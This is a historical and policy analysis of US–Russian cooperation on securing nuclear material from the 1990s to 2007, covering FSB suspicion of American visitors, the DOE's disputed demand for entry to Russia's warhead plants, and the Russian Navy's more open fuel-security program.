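A security service might still think this was worthwhile. Turning away everyone it flagged would stop 18 of the 20 officers, and a single officer could do a lot of damage at a warhead plant. But the refusals would also weaken protection against theft, which the FSB had reason to care about because it was responsible for preventing nuclear terrorism as well.

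The FSB even tested Sarov's defenses. Bukharin, citing a Russian journalist's account, describes an exercise in which an FSB commando unit had to get into the city and show that it could steal a warhead. Its members set up a fake business offering children's tours of holy places, moved into a nearby convent, and found a river that divers could use to get in. The gap this revealed was a reason to accept help, but the exercise also showed FSB officers how easily an innocent-looking organization could be used to scout a secret city.

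The FSB sometimes made accusations it could not sustain. *Researchers accused of working for the CIA* (Alimov, 2004) describes how the FSB charged sociologists from the Russian Academy of Sciences with espionage over a planned study of life in Ozersk, the closed city beside the Mayak plutonium complex. It later dropped the charges.

### The tightening after 1998

For much of the 1990s, the FSB was too weak to act on its suspicions. It went through eight directors between 1991 and 1999 and lost many of its best officers to retirement or better-paid private jobs. It also had less money and fewer informants.

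In 1998 Mikhailov, the minister who had protected the cooperation, resigned amid accusations of corruption, and Putin became head of the FSB. Talmadge writes that former FSB officials began to take senior posts in Minatom, including in offices that oversaw the material security program. A Russian participant told her that the FSB also still sent its people to nuclear institutes as "deputy directors for security". These officers enforced the secrecy laws strictly and were very skeptical of the cooperation. The new officials tended to deny that Russia had a security problem or needed foreign help with it. Even Americans who had made the trip many times now went through intrusive vetting and waited six weeks for a visa. The FSB's influence grew as Putin became prime minister in 1999 and president in 2000.

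The American side changed too from 1997, when DOE began moving decisions about the work from laboratory scientists to headquarters officials, whom the FSB trusted less. FSB representatives also lost their place in early planning, which Talmadge says Russian scientists had given them. These changes make it hard to tell how much of the trouble came from Putin's FSB and how much from DOE's reorganization. In 1999 DOE refused to sign new contracts at the most sensitive sites without better access, and Talmadge thinks this confirmed the security services' suspicions. The services could ask why the Americans would rather leave plutonium badly protected than pay for equipment they could not inspect.

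Relations between the two governments were also getting worse. Bukharin writes that NATO's expansion and its 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia increased anti-Western feeling in Russia and encouraged the FSB to take a harder line. In October 1999, according to Time, FSB agents arrested Igor Sutyagin, a military researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences. Around this time, Russian authorities told the US ambassador, James Collins, that he could not bring his science adviser to the closed city of Krasnoyarsk-26 or see certain joint projects there. Collins canceled the trip, during which he had been due to open a US-funded business center. Nuclear Engineering International reported that when the US energy secretary complained about this at a conference, Russia's atomic energy minister left the room.

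FSB officers also had personal reasons to look for spies. Nikolai Patrushev, who ran the FSB after Putin, recalled that teachers at the KGB academy told students to consider themselves lucky if they ever took part in an espionage case. Bukharin infers that a successful case was a rare chance for promotion. An officer was unlikely to get any credit for letting in a delegation of engineers, and he could expect serious trouble if one of them turned out to be a spy. Some Russian observers thought the FSB as a whole gained politically from chasing spies, real or not.

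These explanations cover the same few years, and nobody has measured how much each one mattered. The NATO bombing cannot have started the change, because the FSB began imposing formal controls in late 1995 and the new appointments came in 1998, both before the bombing. The FSB's recovery as an institution probably mattered more, because it gave officers the power to act on suspicions they already had.

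### Whether the suspicion was justified

Even if none of the visitors were spies, their trip reports gave DOE a good deal of information. According to GAO's *National Security Controls Over Contractors Traveling to Foreign Countries Need Strengthening* (2000), laboratory staff had to report on every official trip abroad, giving their itinerary, describing significant discussions and listing the people they had met. DOE used the reports partly to monitor foreign science. Staff at the four laboratories GAO examined, including all three nuclear weapons laboratories, made about 1,500 trips a year to countries DOE considered sensitive, and Russia was one of the most visited.

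The laboratories also debriefed travelers when they returned. In a fact sheet, the Department of Energy told employees to see a counterintelligence officer before and after visiting a sensitive country. GAO describes the meetings as defensive, since the officers wanted to know whether foreign agents had approached the traveler. But an FSB officer who learned of the meetings would have known only that visitors to Sarov reported to a counterintelligence office when they got home.

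An honest trip report arguing for cooperation could also contain information of military interest, such as what a rival might do next. In September 1991, scientists from Sarov met Lindemuth in Moscow and proposed joint research. Lindemuth argued for cooperation in his trip report, warning that if the United States responded too slowly, the Soviets might work with China on a technology with important military applications.

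American weapons laboratories also did a considerable amount of work for intelligence agencies, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000), written by a team that included a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA. The work was so secret that Livermore's counterintelligence chief learned of projects only by accident. An American scientist visiting Sarov could therefore truthfully deny being a spy while knowing little about what the laboratory did for the CIA.

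The panel's findings also suggest who Zelenkin's "retired military" may have been. In February 1998, after official criticism of security at the laboratories, a presidential directive set up a new counterintelligence program at DOE. The program hired a dozen retired officers from the FBI, the CIA and military intelligence to inspect the laboratories' own defenses against spies. The timing fits Zelenkin's dates, since he spoke a little under four years after the directive. If these were the people he meant, he was right that some came from intelligence services but wrong about their current work. The match is uncertain because the panel does not mention any of them going to Russia. Talmadge offers another possibility. After DOE's reorganization, headquarters officials went along on every trip, so the delegations included more people with management jobs.

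In 1994, as work on material security was starting, DOE officials went to the Moscow headquarters of the FSB, then called the FSK. They explained the program's aims and gave assurances that it was not another American espionage program. These assurances are weak evidence, because officials running a cover operation would have said the same, and honest officials might not have known about one.

Zelenkin's evidence was no better. In the remarks Bukharin quotes, he named no officers and described no operation. Russian media carried stories about American spying at the nuclear sites, but Bukharin gives no example of the FSB prosecuting an American who worked on nuclear security. The FSB would have had good reason to publicize such a case, as it did with Pope's by making a film about it. The lack of a prosecution in Bukharin's account is some evidence against widespread spying by visitors, though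 a careful spy might never have been caught.

The FSB was right that American visits to Sarov gave the US government information about Russia's nuclear complex. Zelenkin's stronger claim, that the visitors were spies, remains unproven. It is not publicly known whether any of them was an intelligence officer, or whether American intelligence agencies used the trip reports.

American counterintelligence officers were just as suspicious of Russians. GAO (1997) warned that the weapons laboratories were admitting foreigners without the background checks that DOE's rules required. Government Executive (1997) reported that only 451 of the 2,237 Russian visitors between 1994 and 1996 had been checked. After a scandal over alleged Chinese spying, Congress went further than the FSB had and suspended visits from all sensitive countries, although the energy secretary could grant waivers. The Redmond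 Panel approved of this "shock therapy".

Each side could also mistake the other's precautions for espionage. DOE counterintelligence officials counted more than 75 attempts between 1995 and 1999 to spy on traveling laboratory staff. According to GAO, foreign intelligence services often started with a traveler's visa application, learned what they could about the traveler, and then searched their luggage or followed them. Bukharin describes the FSB checking visitors in much the same way.

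One delegation noticed three times the usual number of security officers, who sat in on every meeting and read all its e-mails. Another traveler's wife told him on the phone that she would be playing bingo on a bus trip, and the next day someone asked him, "What is bingo?" DOE kept the countries' names secret, so these hosts may not have been Russian. If they were, the officers may only have been checking whether their guests were spies.

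### The case for working with the FSB

Bukharin thought DOE should deal with the FSB directly. American officials had mostly treated it as an outside obstacle, even though its officers inspected nuclear sites and would take command if terrorists attacked one. He suggested that DOE sign a memorandum of cooperation with the FSB and start with nuclear material and power plants. They could exchange unclassified information on how to test a site's defenses and assess threats, and on what kind of attack a site should be able to withstand.

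There were some precedents. The FSB had a direct line to the CIA's and FBI's offices in Moscow, and in 1999 it had signed an agreement with the US Drug Enforcement Administration. When the two governments were negotiating an exchange of secret information about dismantling warheads, each let the other's experts visit to check that their own country's secrets would be safe. Security officers were useful in that arrangement because their job was to make an exchange possible.

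Bukharin also reports that cooperation between the CIA and Russia's foreign intelligence service suffered badly in 1994, when the FBI caught Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer spying for Russia. When the United States told Moscow about Russian institutes with links to Iran, the FSB replied that the information was too vague to use. American agencies would not give details because they feared someone in the FSB would warn the institutes. Corruption was also a danger. In 2002 a Moscow court convicted an FSB lieutenant colonel of stealing more than 10,000 highly classified documents and selling them to Russian businesses.

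The FSB also could not have solved the access problem alone. It could keep people out, but Minatom decided which nuclear information was secret. For example, the exact composition of Russia's weapons plutonium was classified, which made it harder to work together on storing the material. Only Minatom, in consultation with the Ministry of Defense, could declassify the composition.

Bukharin expected that the FSB would always be somewhat suspicious, and a memorandum would not have changed how its officers earned promotions. Joint planning might still have reduced false alarms, because an officer who had helped plan a visit would know why an engineer needed to ask about a door sensor. In the invented example above, if joint planning cut the share of innocent visitors who raised suspicion from 20 percent to 5 percent, the FSB would flag 49 innocent people instead of 196, and about 27 percent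 of those it flagged would be intelligence officers. But real spies could also learn which questions were acceptable, so the FSB might catch fewer of them.

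## The dispute over entering Russia's warhead plants, 1995–2007

Russia assembled and dismantled its nuclear warheads at four plants in closed cities: Avangard in Sarov, Elektrokhimpribor in Lesnoy, the Instrument Making Plant in Trekhgorny and START in Zarechny. According to Talmadge, each held thousands or tens of thousands of kilograms of both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. DOE wanted to help protect this material, but as of 2000 no foreigner had ever visited one of the plants, and Russian experts said their laws forbade it. In the winter of 1997–98 DOE agreed to help without entering the plants, but in 1999 it demanded entry and Russia refused. Two warhead sites were still off limits in 2007.

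Bukharin, Bunn and Luongo (2000), in *Renewing the Partnership*, give the fullest account of the dispute. They present it as a lesson in how not to treat a partner and mostly blame DOE. Talmadge repeats several of their passages, which partly explains why the two accounts agree. The auditors who wanted more physical access wrote separately.

### Assurances at the two design centers

When the laboratories began working together on nuclear security in 1994, both sides could see that some buildings holding a lot of vulnerable material would stay closed to Americans. With DOE's approval, the scientists looked for other proof that American equipment was in place and in use, which they called "assurances". Their joint plan of September 1995 listed certificates signed by Russian officials, technical reports from Russian institutes, and photographs and videotapes of the installed equipment. They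 agreed that a certificate would generally not be enough without pictures.

The American project leaders for Sarov and Snezhinsk, the two weapons design centers, then worked out the details with their Russian counterparts. Russian experts assessed a building's weak points and designed the upgrade, using some American software and methods. The two sides discussed what equipment the building needed and why. The Americans paid for it, and the Russians installed it and sent back the reports and pictures.

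This kept the most sensitive document, the list of weak points, in Russian hands, and DOE had to trust Russian judgment about what each building needed. The FSB was still suspicious, and Bukharin and colleagues credit the Russian project leaders with considerable courage for arguing the case inside their own system.

In 2001 GAO reported that Russian staff at Sarov had received American components to install in some of the closed buildings. DOE's reviewers saw small improvements but still rated the risk of theft as high.

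### The first plan for the warhead plants

The laboratories began talking to representatives of the warhead plants in late 1994, and early discussions were promising. In 1995, however, senior officials decided that a commission led by Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin should write a report for Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin on the security of Russia's nuclear material. The Defense and State Departments insisted that the report include the laboratories' tentative plans.

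The Russian scientists had not yet persuaded their own government to accept those plans. They usually settled the details before showing officials a proposal, but the draft report revealed this one while they were still working on it. Russian officials studied the draft closely and struck out the warhead plants. Bukharin and colleagues date the halt to the fall of 1995 and attribute it to the FSB, which fits Talmadge's account if FSB officers were among the draft's readers. The two governments never finished the report.

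The laboratories needed about two years to recover. In 1997 experts at the Russian weapons laboratories persuaded Minatom and the FSB to allow a first project at the plants, installing Russian-made radiation monitors at the exits. The choice was cautious because installing a monitor at an exit reveals little about the work inside. It was also useful. Even Pantex, the Texas plant that does the same work for the United States, had lacked monitors at some exits until inspectors noticed in 1986.

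Both sides understood that the monitors would lead to talks about fuller protection. In the winter of 1997–98, DOE and Minatom signed an agreement to use assurances at the four plants, with no American visits. The methods were much the same as at Sarov and Snezhinsk. DOE also asked Congress for more money for the plants in its fiscal year 1998 budget.

### What an assurance could prove

Assurances could show fairly well that workers had installed the equipment properly, but they were weaker evidence of the other things DOE wanted to learn by going inside: what material a building held, what protection it needed and whether the site still used the equipment.

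| Assurance | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate | Which official takes responsibility | Whether the official is telling the truth |
| Technical report | Whether the design makes sense for the building described | Whether the description is accurate |
| Photographs or videotape | That the equipment was in place when someone filmed it | What the containers hold, and what happened later |
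| Operating records | How often a device ran or failed | Whether guards respond to its alarms |
| Remote video | What is happening in front of the camera | Everything out of view |
| Visit by one approved person | Things that nobody chose to film | Conditions after the visit |

In a hypothetical case, DOE pays for 20 door sensors and receives a videotape of a technician reading out 20 matching serial numbers and setting off each alarm. The tape is good evidence that nobody sold the sensors, but poor evidence that there is plutonium behind the doors, because a camera can't show what is inside a sealed can. The site also chooses what to film, and a manager would be unlikely to send DOE a picture of a gate propped open for convenience, like the one GAO's auditors saw on a visit.

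A certificate is more credible if the official who signs it would be punished for lying. DOE could punish a site by withholding its next contract, but only if it found out about the lie. The scientists therefore wanted several kinds of evidence at once, because a certificate, a videotape and months of operating records that all agree are much harder to fake than a certificate alone.

The Pentagon used another method to check that American-supplied railcars were carrying warheads to be dismantled. It relied on "trusted agents", Russian citizens who worked for American contractors. Russia authorized them to visit the sites, and the United States certified them as trustworthy. An agent could notice things that a site would not film, but Russian authorities could put pressure on him. Bukharin and colleagues wrote that DOE did not seem to have considered using such agents. The National Academies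 similarly recommended qualified Russian intermediaries for the warhead plants because American officials would probably never enter the most sensitive buildings.

Physical access could show that a site was still using its equipment only if visitors kept returning. DOE finished its upgrades at one site in 1998, when either a visit or a videotape would have shown a working system, but could not return from 1999 through 2002. When its staff got back in, they found the equipment in severe disrepair, and DOE spent about $800,000 to fix the problems, according to GAO's 2007 report.

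### How DOE took control from the laboratories

Several officials who had protected the laboratories' role left the government in early 1997. A group of mid-level DOE officials then merged the lab-to-lab and government-to-government tracks, pushed most laboratory experts out of senior positions in Washington, and moved negotiations back to the ministries.

They had reasons for this. The program's budget had grown from a little over $40 million in fiscal year 1995 to almost $115 million two years later. Officials complained to Talmadge that the scientists had no overall ranking of sites and worked building by building. Some scientists chose projects to build trust, even if other projects would have protected material sooner. Others seemed too eager to promote their own laboratory's products. Federal oversight was also thin, with only four federal employees responsible for overseeing the program's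 80 projects in fiscal year 1998.

DOE officials worried that one damning audit could end the program. As a senior laboratory official told Talmadge, "If one lab gets cancer, we all get chemotherapy." Newspapers were full of stories about Russian corruption and stolen aid. Russian sites moved American money through complicated chains of accounts to keep tax collectors and creditors from seizing it, which made the payments hard to trace. At a few sites other than the design centers and warhead plants, Russian experts may have misled Americans about what was in a building.

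In 1998 DOE wrote a standard set of guidelines for every site in Russia and created the Technical Survey Team, a small group of laboratory specialists, to check projects against them. No Russians helped write the guidelines. DOE also applied them to projects already under way, and it froze or canceled some that its own scientists had negotiated. The survey team argued that it could not properly review work in buildings closed to Americans, and it tended to criticize those projects. But its members generally did not visit Russian sites. Even for buildings Americans could enter, they relied on documents and interviews with the American project teams.

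Hecker said it took about two years for the laboratories to go from being "the brains of the program" to being its hands. *Nuclear Materials*, an archived history of the laboratories' cooperation, also dates much of the progress to the first four years, when DOE's leaders worked closely with them. The laboratories had an interest in that view, but the officials who replaced them were in a weaker position in Russia because they lacked the personal relationships that had made assurances acceptable.

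### The ultimatum of September 1999

The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Material Protection, Control, and Accounting Program* (1999), an internal audit dated September 16, was the immediate trigger for the ultimatum. In six of the nine projects the auditors examined, the American teams lacked the access or the information about nuclear material they needed to set priorities and check that upgrades worked. In one case, the team had never asked to enter.

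The auditors also found $929,000 of spending that had done little to reduce the risk of theft:

- $358,000 for equipment meant for a facility that handled only low-enriched uranium
- $135,000 for equipment that a reactor would need only if its operators converted the core, which they had not firmly agreed to do
- $436,000 for a fiber-optic network that the project team had not connected to any security purpose

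These purchases are weak evidence for demanding more physical access, because the auditors blamed them on contractors who had not followed DOE's guidelines and on limited federal oversight. Separately, the auditors worried that DOE had less assurance that upgrades in closed buildings were justified, properly installed and in use. They recommended a clear policy on how much access a project needed. They also listed photographs, videotapes, certificates and operating records among the ways teams had been checking equipment.

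DOE's managers used the audit to justify a much harder line. They instructed the American project leaders to tell their Russian counterparts that the signed access agreements were no longer satisfactory. Russia did not offer more access, and that month DOE stopped new contracts at the two design centers and the four warhead plants, though work under existing contracts continued.

Bukharin and colleagues add a seventh site, Elektrostal, where Russia was the side that failed to keep a promise. It had repeatedly agreed to extend the work to the factory's highly enriched uranium line but never let Americans in. DOE saw little point in spending more on the neighboring line, whose uranium was useless for a bomb.

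At the other six sites, DOE was breaking agreements it had approved. Bukharin and colleagues call this bad faith and a blunder "of colossal proportions". The Russian experts had taken political risks to get the agreements through their own system, and DOE had made them look foolish. Russian participants reported that the FSB then further hardened its position on access.

Russia's argument rested on its secrecy law. Minatom's experts had told the Americans from the beginning that they could not promise entry to a warhead plant, because the FSB controlled access and the law prohibited such visits. The law did allow exceptions, as when Russia let an American general into a warhead storage site in 1997, but DOE wanted regular visits.

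DOE's best argument was that it could not afford to protect every building open to it, so it made sense to start with those where it could check the work. In March 2000 Gottemoeller, by then a senior DOE official, told Congress that "we have more access than we have money to spend" at sensitive sites. The argument was weakened by how much of the material was in the closed buildings, and it stopped being convincing once Congress provided more money.

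### What the two governments signed in October

On October 2, 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson and Minatom's head, Yevgeny Adamov, signed the *Agreement Regarding Cooperation in the Area of Nuclear Material Physical Protection, Control and Accounting*. Negotiators had agreed on the text before DOE stopped the contracts.

Article IV required Russia to admit Americans, in accordance with Russian law, to the places where joint work was going on. Where the law restricted entry, DOE and Minatom had to work out "alternative flexible, nonintrusive and mutually acceptable methods" that did not require entry. But Article VII gave Americans the right to check the quality of the work "through access to those locations", and did not repeat the exception for restricted places.

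Each side could therefore point to a clause in its favor. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that DOE's policy was directly contrary to the agreement. Their reading is better, because the alternatives in Article IV would be pointless if Article VII always required a visit. DOE could still turn down a particular project, since the agreement said only that the two sides "may cooperate" at facilities they both accepted. But refusing assurances everywhere was hard to reconcile with a duty to develop them.

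DOE softened its written policy within a few months. Its January 2000 guidance kept physical access as the preferred method but let project teams propose a combination of photographs, videotapes, certificates from site directors and a visit by one member of the American team. DOE would pay only after the assurances arrived. In March, DOE officials were still telling Congress that sites that refused access did not get contracts. By February 2001 DOE was trying out the new approach at Sarov and Snezhinsk but had reached no agreements under it, according to GAO.

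Meanwhile DOE had proposed that only a small "access team" enter the sensitive buildings, so that few Americans would see them. In the spring of 2000 Russia responded by proposing to put all the program's American visitors under direct FSB supervision, even at civilian sites where access had been easy. Russia seems to have dropped this idea. In May the two sides agreed on limited access and new work in some additional areas of the two design centers, but the agreement did not include the warhead plants.

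### Reciprocity at Mayak and Hanford

Mayak, the plutonium complex in the Urals, had opened differently. In early 1994 Russia would not let Americans into any site that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium. That summer, American officials invited Russian experts to Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and showed them how it protected its material. After seeing what kind of visit the Americans had in mind, the Russians agreed to cooperate on protecting 30 tons of civilian plutonium at Mayak.

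Joint work at Mayak began in 1996 under the government-to-government track. The plant stored more than 5,000 containers of plutonium in trenches, and the main upgrade was to cover them with interlocking one-ton concrete blocks, which DOE paid for. A thief would need time to move the blocks, and alarms and cameras would meanwhile alert the guards. Staff also put a bar code and a tamper-resistant seal on each container. By February 2001 the blocks protected more than 15 tons of plutonium, and by January 2003 DOE had secured 28 tons at Mayak.

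But Russia also used Hanford to limit access, keeping Americans out of the parts of Mayak that corresponded to areas of Hanford closed to Russian experts. Talmadge describes this as an example of rigid bargaining between governments, since nobody at Mayak worked out assurances for the closed areas. The rule was fair, but it wasn't based on where the material was most at risk. It also tied American access in Russia to security decisions in the United States. When Congress restricted foreign visits to American laboratories after the Chinese spying scandal, it gave Russia a reason to restrict access too.

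The United States also restricted access. Russian experts had seen more of the American weapons complex than Americans had seen of Russia's, but the US Navy made it clear that it would never show them the American equivalent of Elektrostal's highly enriched uranium line for naval fuel. Bukharin and colleagues recommended offering Russians access to the American equivalents of everything DOE wanted to see in Russia. They argued that this would, among other benefits, teach American officials how hard such visits were to arrange.

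### What the 2001 access agreement changed

In September 2001 DOE and Minatom signed an agreement on access. In April 2002 DOE said the agreement would allow new work at several previously closed buildings in the weapons complex, but it did not. The agreement set administrative procedures: which DOE staff could visit, how many visits they could make and how long they could stay. It did not oblige Russia to open any particular building.

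These rules addressed a Russian complaint that American teams changed constantly, which Minatom and the FSB suspected was a way of collecting intelligence. A fixed list of names let security officers check each visitor once, but it also gave officials a new reason to turn people away. In July 2002, GAO auditors asked to visit Mayak and a civilian fuel plant in Novosibirsk. Minatom refused because they were not on the list, so the auditors met the plants' managers elsewhere. Both American and Russian officials told the auditors that the agreement had done little to open new buildings and had in some cases reduced access.

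GAO's counts for the weapons complex show how slowly the work went.

| Date | Buildings counted | Finished | Closed to DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | 127 | 9 (7%) | 93 (73%) |
| January 2003 | 133 | 14 (11%) | 98 (74%) |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because the 2003 count included central alarm stations. DOE had finished 85 of 110 buildings at civilian and naval fuel sites by January 2003, but its officials said work had not begun at any of the four warhead plants.

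By then, DOE had more money than it could use on the buildings it was allowed to enter. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added $150 million to the program's budget for fiscal year 2002. The share of spending that went to securing buildings fell from an average of 72 percent in 1993–2000 to 43 percent in 2001–2002, as DOE spent more on guards, safer transport, nuclear regulations and maintenance. GAO considered this work important but warned that it did not directly protect the remaining buildings. DOE replied that it was signing more contracts, but GAO rejected the number of contracts as a poor measure of progress because many were small or unrelated to protecting buildings.

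A rough calculation shows what the demand for entry had to achieve to be worthwhile. Suppose that upgrades work in 90 percent of buildings that Americans can inspect, but in only 60 percent of those covered by assurances. (Both percentages are invented.) With 35 of the 133 buildings open, as in January 2003, using assurances for the other 98 would give

(0.9 × 35) + (0.6 × 98) ≈ 90 working upgrades

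If DOE accepted only physical access, it would need access to about 100 buildings to do as well. It would still need access to 57 if assurances worked only 20 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that DOE had enough money and that Russia would have accepted assurances for every closed building. The first assumption became reasonable after 2001, but the second is doubtful. The calculation also leaves out the risk DOE's managers feared most, that a scandal over missing equipment would end the whole program.

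By this time DOE was making some use of alternatives. At Snezhinsk it used video and photographs to assess the weak points of one closed part of a building. It also offered to build or convert central storage buildings, so that a site could move its material out of many secret buildings into one that Americans could help protect. DOE had agreed in principle to do this for at least one site, but it had no final agreement with Minatom, and construction had not begun.

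### The two sites still closed in 2007

More of the weapons complex opened over the next few years. DOE and Rosatom, Minatom's successor, agreed on substitutes for visits, such as remote video monitoring, and work began at some previously inaccessible buildings. In June 2005 they signed a joint plan for the remaining work at 20 civilian and weapons sites. DOE officials told GAO that they had received access to almost all the sites and buildings in the plan. The wider access followed a summit in Bratislava that February, where the two presidents had promised closer cooperation on nuclear security, so the substitutes may not have been the only reason for it.

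By the end of fiscal year 2006, DOE reported that it had secured 92 of the 124 weapons-complex buildings where it planned to work. GAO warned that 51 of these had received only rapid upgrades. The other 41 had all their planned equipment. This mattered because most of the measures against theft by employees, which DOE considered the greatest threat, came in the second phase, after the rapid upgrades.

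The joint plan left out two sites where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads. DOE believed they held hundreds of metric tons of weapons-usable material in many buildings. The number of plants closed to the US had fallen from four to two, but this does not prove that Russia had opened the others, since a plant that stopped handling warheads could also drop out of the count.

In November 2004 DOE tried reciprocity again, showing senior Russian officials some of the most sensitive sites in the American weapons complex, including Pantex. Rosatom did not offer a visit to its own warhead plants in return. The tour of Hanford ten years earlier had helped open Mayak, but at Mayak the Americans had wanted to protect stored civilian plutonium, while a visit to a warhead plant could reveal how Russia built its weapons. The FSB was also much stronger than it had been in 1994.

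DOE then offered to help without going in, as it had agreed to do in the winter of 1997–98. Rosatom turned this down too, saying it was not interested in cooperating at these sites. Bukharin and colleagues had warned in 2000 that DOE's ultimatum would do long-lasting damage, and the refusal is consistent with that. But the earlier agreement had produced little at the plants in the well over a year it was in force before DOE abandoned it, and the FSB might have stopped the work anyway as it regained power. By 2007 Russia did not want American equipment at the last two sites, so the two governments were no longer arguing about how to check it.

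## Why the Russian Navy opened its nuclear fuel sites

While DOE and Minatom argued over the warhead plants, the Russian Navy was letting a small American team into its stores of submarine fuel. The fuel was highly enriched uranium whose design and composition were secret, and the main store in the north was inside a naval base. At the start of 2001, DOE's teams could enter every building that GAO listed under naval fuel, but not most of the weapons complex.

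### Which buildings GAO counted

The naval fuel category had 36 "buildings", some of which were ships. Thirteen were at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which designs naval reactors but does not belong to the Navy. Ten were at four naval fuel sites on land, and three were at a Defense Ministry research center. Three Navy refueling ships and a service ship for Russia's civilian icebreakers each counted as two buildings, probably because DOE also installed equipment where they docked. GAO's list of sites does not account for the last two. Fewer than half of the 36 clearly belonged to the Navy.

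GAO's category of "nuclear weapons laboratories" also included the four warhead plants, but they had only 12 of the category's 127 buildings. Excluding them would lower the share of buildings that were closed only from 73 to 70 percent.

The naval category left out Elektrostal and the Navy's 42 warhead sites, which would have made the Navy's fuel and weapons look less open. GAO counted Elektrostal, the Minatom factory that made the Navy's fuel, as civilian. DOE had started work at the warhead sites in 1999, but its teams had entered only seven of them. They saw others by driving past, parking nearby or walking up to the perimeter. If each warhead site counted as one building, 45 percent of the naval total would have been closed, slightly more than the 41 percent for all the buildings in GAO's count.

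### A go-between and a four-person team

The fullest account of the program is *U.S.-Russian Naval Security Upgrades* (Maerli 2002), by a Norwegian researcher who relied mainly on interviews with the Americans involved. Talmadge's account overlaps with his because it draws on his work. Outsiders could check little of this, because confidentiality agreements barred both sides from releasing unpublished information without everyone's consent.

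The Navy's own people were stealing its fuel. Maerli lists five thefts or attempted thefts of fuel in the north between July 1993 and October 1994, and a sixth in 1996. In the first, two sailors from a radiation protection unit took two fuel elements weighing 4.5 kilograms each. Four months later, three officers stole fuel from a store in Murmansk. Often the only protection was a decaying fence and a padlock.

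In February 1995 the Navy's commander, Admiral Gromov, attended a demonstration at the Kurchatov Institute, which had signed its first security contract with Los Alamos the year before. In March he asked the institute to help protect naval fuel. The Navy was not allowed to sign contracts with American laboratories, but the institute was, and it did not need Minatom's permission. The institute became the general contractor, hired Russian firms and lobbied for the program in Russia.

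In May 1996 the two sides agreed that one small American team would handle every project, and DOE chose four specialists from four laboratories. The Russians made it a condition of the work that this team and its DOE manager stay the same. They repeated this condition in December 1997, and the same people later worked with the Pacific Fleet. At Minatom's sites, by contrast, American teams changed constantly.

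The Navy chose one site at a time and watched how the work went before offering another. It also watched the same Americans improve security for the icebreaker fleet near Murmansk. One team member recalled "zero tolerance for failure".

At each site, American and Russian specialists assessed the defenses together, using an American computer model called ASSESS. They discussed what data to put into it and had to agree on a design before Russian contractors built anything. Afterward they reviewed the finished work together instead of holding strict formal inspections. Maerli thought the Americans may have lost some insight this way but probably gained more from what the Russians told them voluntarily.

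The Americans still had ways to check the work. They paid only after the Russians had documented the work and demonstrated the results. The Navy certified each finished upgrade in writing, and American representatives generally inspected the upgrade. When one site had too few guards, the Americans withheld all money until the Navy added more. The Navy realized it would have to meet the same standard everywhere, which gave it a reason to move its fuel to fewer sites.

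Admiral Nikolai Yurasov, who headed an inspectorate for nuclear and radiation safety, pushed for the program within the Russian military. Talmadge writes that leadership from him and others in the Navy reduced tensions with the FSB, but her source, Maerli, says only that support from senior officers made it easier to communicate with the FSB and other agencies. Neither quotes an FSB officer, so it is unclear whether Yurasov persuaded the FSB or had the rank to overrule its objections.

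The program also avoided the disputes over reciprocity that limited access at Mayak. The US Navy refused to let Russians visit its bases, and Americans in the program feared that the cooperation would end if the Russians asked for such visits, but they never did. The US Navy also insisted that the American team know very little about the Navy's nuclear secrets. A Russian counterintelligence officer might have found that reassuring, since people who knew little about American submarines would have been poorly prepared to spy on Russian ones.

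### Site 49

The first and most important naval project was Site 49, inside the base at Severomorsk, about nine miles from Murmansk. It was the Northern Fleet's main onshore store of reactor fuel and held tens of tons of weapons-usable uranium. American experts first visited in May 1996, and DOE finished the upgrades in September 1999.

The two sides built an annex that doubled Site 49's capacity. They strengthened the walls and ceilings, and added fences, cameras, alarms and monitors to detect nuclear material leaving the site. The guards received radios, helmets, bulletproof vests and barriers against gunfire. The Navy then moved all the Northern Fleet's fresh (unused) fuel to the site. DOE's survey team, which was often critical of work elsewhere, found that the upgrades had significantly reduced the risk of theft.

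In July 2002 GAO's auditors visited Site 49 on the same trip on which Minatom turned them away from two of its own sites.

Even at the Navy's sites, the Americans did not have full access. The designers of the accounting system had no access to classified data about the fuel, which protected Russian secrets but made the system less reliable. As of 2003, no American team had visited the old depots to check that the Navy had left nothing behind.

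### Talmadge's explanation

Talmadge argues that this kind of cooperation works when officials and scientists divide the work properly. Officials should set the overall goals, secure political support and money, coordinate the program and provide a legal framework. Scientists should negotiate individual projects with their foreign counterparts, write the technical plans and oversee the work. She expects cooperation to suffer if either group takes over the other's job.

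The naval program is her main evidence that the balance mattered, because it kept going after DOE headquarters took over the main program in 1997. Both programs dealt with the same Russian government, secrecy law and FSB, and both went through the crisis over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. But in the naval program, the original scientists still made most of the decisions with their Russian partners.

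The scientists kept their role partly because the laboratory leading the naval work was in the home state of a powerful US senator, whom Talmadge does not name. The senator's staff intervened whenever DOE headquarters threatened to give the work to another laboratory.

Talmadge admits that many details are "murky" and that any explanation is somewhat speculative. Maerli's *U.S.-Russian Naval Security Upgrades* (2003), an updated version of his article, also credits the program's success largely to its flexible, stepwise approach and to trust. But people who worked on a successful program are likely to credit their own way of working.

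### Other explanations

The thefts probably explain why the Navy asked for help, but not why officials in both governments left the program alone for so long. Talmadge rejects the idea that the thefts simply frightened the Navy into cooperating, because arguably more serious thefts at other Russian sites had not had the same result. But the owners of those sites may have reacted differently. According to Maerli, the Navy admitted early on that it had a problem with insiders, while Minatom tended to see poor security as a shortage of money.

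The Navy's political independence may have mattered more. The Navy could make its own arrangements, and its chain of command left local officers little room to resist. The best evidence is that Minatom kept Americans away from the highly enriched uranium at its Elektrostal factory, but the Navy let them in once the fuel made there reached a naval store. Ownership was not the only difference, though, since a visit to the factory could have revealed how the fuel was made.

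Talmadge also thinks the naval program's small budget made the program less attractive to officials who might have wanted to control it. The program received less than 10 percent of American spending on Russian nuclear material security from 1996 to 1999. But its budget was small mainly because it covered few buildings. The table divides DOE's spending on installing equipment through September 2000 by the number of buildings, using GAO's figures for early 2001.

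| Type of site | Closed to American teams | Upgrades finished | Spending per building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval fuel | 0% | 58% | $1.5 million |
| Civilian | 12% | 57% | $1.5 million |
| Weapons complex | 73% | 7% | $1.1 million |

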